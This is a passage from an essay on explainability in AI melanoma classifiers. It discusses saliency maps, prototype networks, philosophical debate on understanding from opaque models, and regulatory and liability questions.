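Rudin's other complaint, that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell the user how the network uses it, fits better. In her example, the saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph. Authors often print only the map for the correct class, so readers can't see this similarity. Papers on melanoma could fix this with almost no extra work by printing the naevus map beside the melanoma map.

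For images, Rudin's alternative is a prototype network. During training, it selects parts of the training images as prototypes of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype, and adds up the weighted similarities to get the score for each class. These similarities show how the network reached the score, so no second method has to reconstruct the computation. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

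A prototype network for dermoscopy might match the rim of a new lesion to a rim with irregular streaks. That would be more informative than a heatmap, but the network measures resemblance with its own learned filters. The dermatologist would again have to guess whether the rims matched because both have streaks or because both are dark brown.

Dermatologists already have another kind of readable model, the seven-point checklist. Chanda and colleagues' first classifier resembled it in that it counted named criteria. That classifier was about as accurate as the network trained without dermatologists' annotations, so the readable rule did not noticeably reduce accuracy in that comparison, as Rudin would predict.

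However, only the last step is readable. A neural network still decides whether the criteria are present, and it may have learned to detect something else, as Rahman and colleagues' veil control probably had. A clinician who reads "melanoma, because of a blue-whitish veil" can at least look for the veil and, if it isn't there, recognise the mistake. A saliency map centred on the lesion would not have let her do this.

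Amann and colleagues accept that a model's own reasoning is generally a more accurate explanation than a later approximation. But they doubt that readable models can match modern networks on every task, and they think approximate explanations probably still have value. Rudin responds partly with a theoretical argument that when a dataset allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is probably readable. Young and colleagues' networks were equally accurate but had different maps, which suggests that dermoscopy data do allow different models. This doesn't show that any of those models is readable, and Rudin admits that readable models may be hard to find.

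If she is right, a heatmap on the lesion is a substitute for a better model. It lets developers offer what looks like a reason without trying to build a classifier whose reasoning people can understand.

### Does understanding need transparency?

In the philosophy of science paper *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) asks whether people can understand something in the world through a model that they don't fully understand. She argues that the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents.

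She begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. We learn the same thing from the model whether we run it on a computer or by hand. Schelling at first lacked evidence that people in real cities move for such reasons.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One predicts diseases from medical records, one guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and one identifies melanoma. She thinks the melanoma network gives the most understanding, because doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer. The network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, even though nobody can follow its calculations.

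But that knowledge connects melanoma to the appearance of moles, and we also need a link between the appearance of moles and the classifier's output. If a network relied on ink, what dermatologists know about streaks would still be true but would have no bearing on the prediction. Sullivan accepts that a model may rely on such proxies and suggests that saliency maps can help to find them. She holds that different kinds of saliency testing show enough about how a model works. This is hard to accept for Grad-CAM, because its maps did not show that a network relied on coloured patches when the photograph contained none.

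Sullivan has since restated her view in a way that does not depend on heatmaps. She writes that the higher-level features a model relies on matter more than the inner details of how it works. Changing one feature at a time and recording the output identifies those features more directly than heatmaps do.

Jensen (2026) replies in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain. Jensen accepts that the models reveal real dependencies in data, but argues that "mechanism uncertainty" limits our understanding because we don't know which causes produce those dependencies. For example, a classifier could show that darker lesions are more often melanomas without showing why.

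A dermatologist can use a reliable sign to decide on a biopsy without knowing its biology, but knowing why the sign is linked to melanoma helps to predict where it will remain reliable. For example, a ruler in the image predicts melanoma only where doctors tend to place rulers beside suspicious lesions, while pigment comes from the lesion itself and goes with the patient to any clinic.

### What the law has asked for

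Amann and colleagues reviewed the law as it stood in 2020 and found only vague requirements. In a discussion paper on AI-based devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for an appropriate level of transparency for users but did not mention explainability. The EU's Medical Device Regulation called for accountability and transparency but did not specifically require AI devices to be explainable. The review described no requirement for saliency maps. Amann and colleagues expected regulators to become more precise, and the EU has since adopted its AI Act, so the review is not a reliable guide to manufacturers' current duties.

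They also discuss liability. Some legal scholars thought that contract and tort law would probably make explainability a prerequisite, because doctors may have to use certain AI tools to avoid malpractice claims. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, still ask whether explainability is worth seeking and, if so, to what extent.

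A legal right to an explanation would not necessarily help. Rudin pointed out that under the EU's data protection law it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. If it does not have to be, a manufacturer could comply with a heatmap that misleads the doctor.

Rudin therefore proposes two rules about models instead. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Under the milder rule, the manufacturer of an opaque dermoscopic classifier might have to publish the accuracy of a checklist-based classifier next to that of its own product. Hospitals could then see how much accuracy, if any, they would gain by using the opaque classifier.
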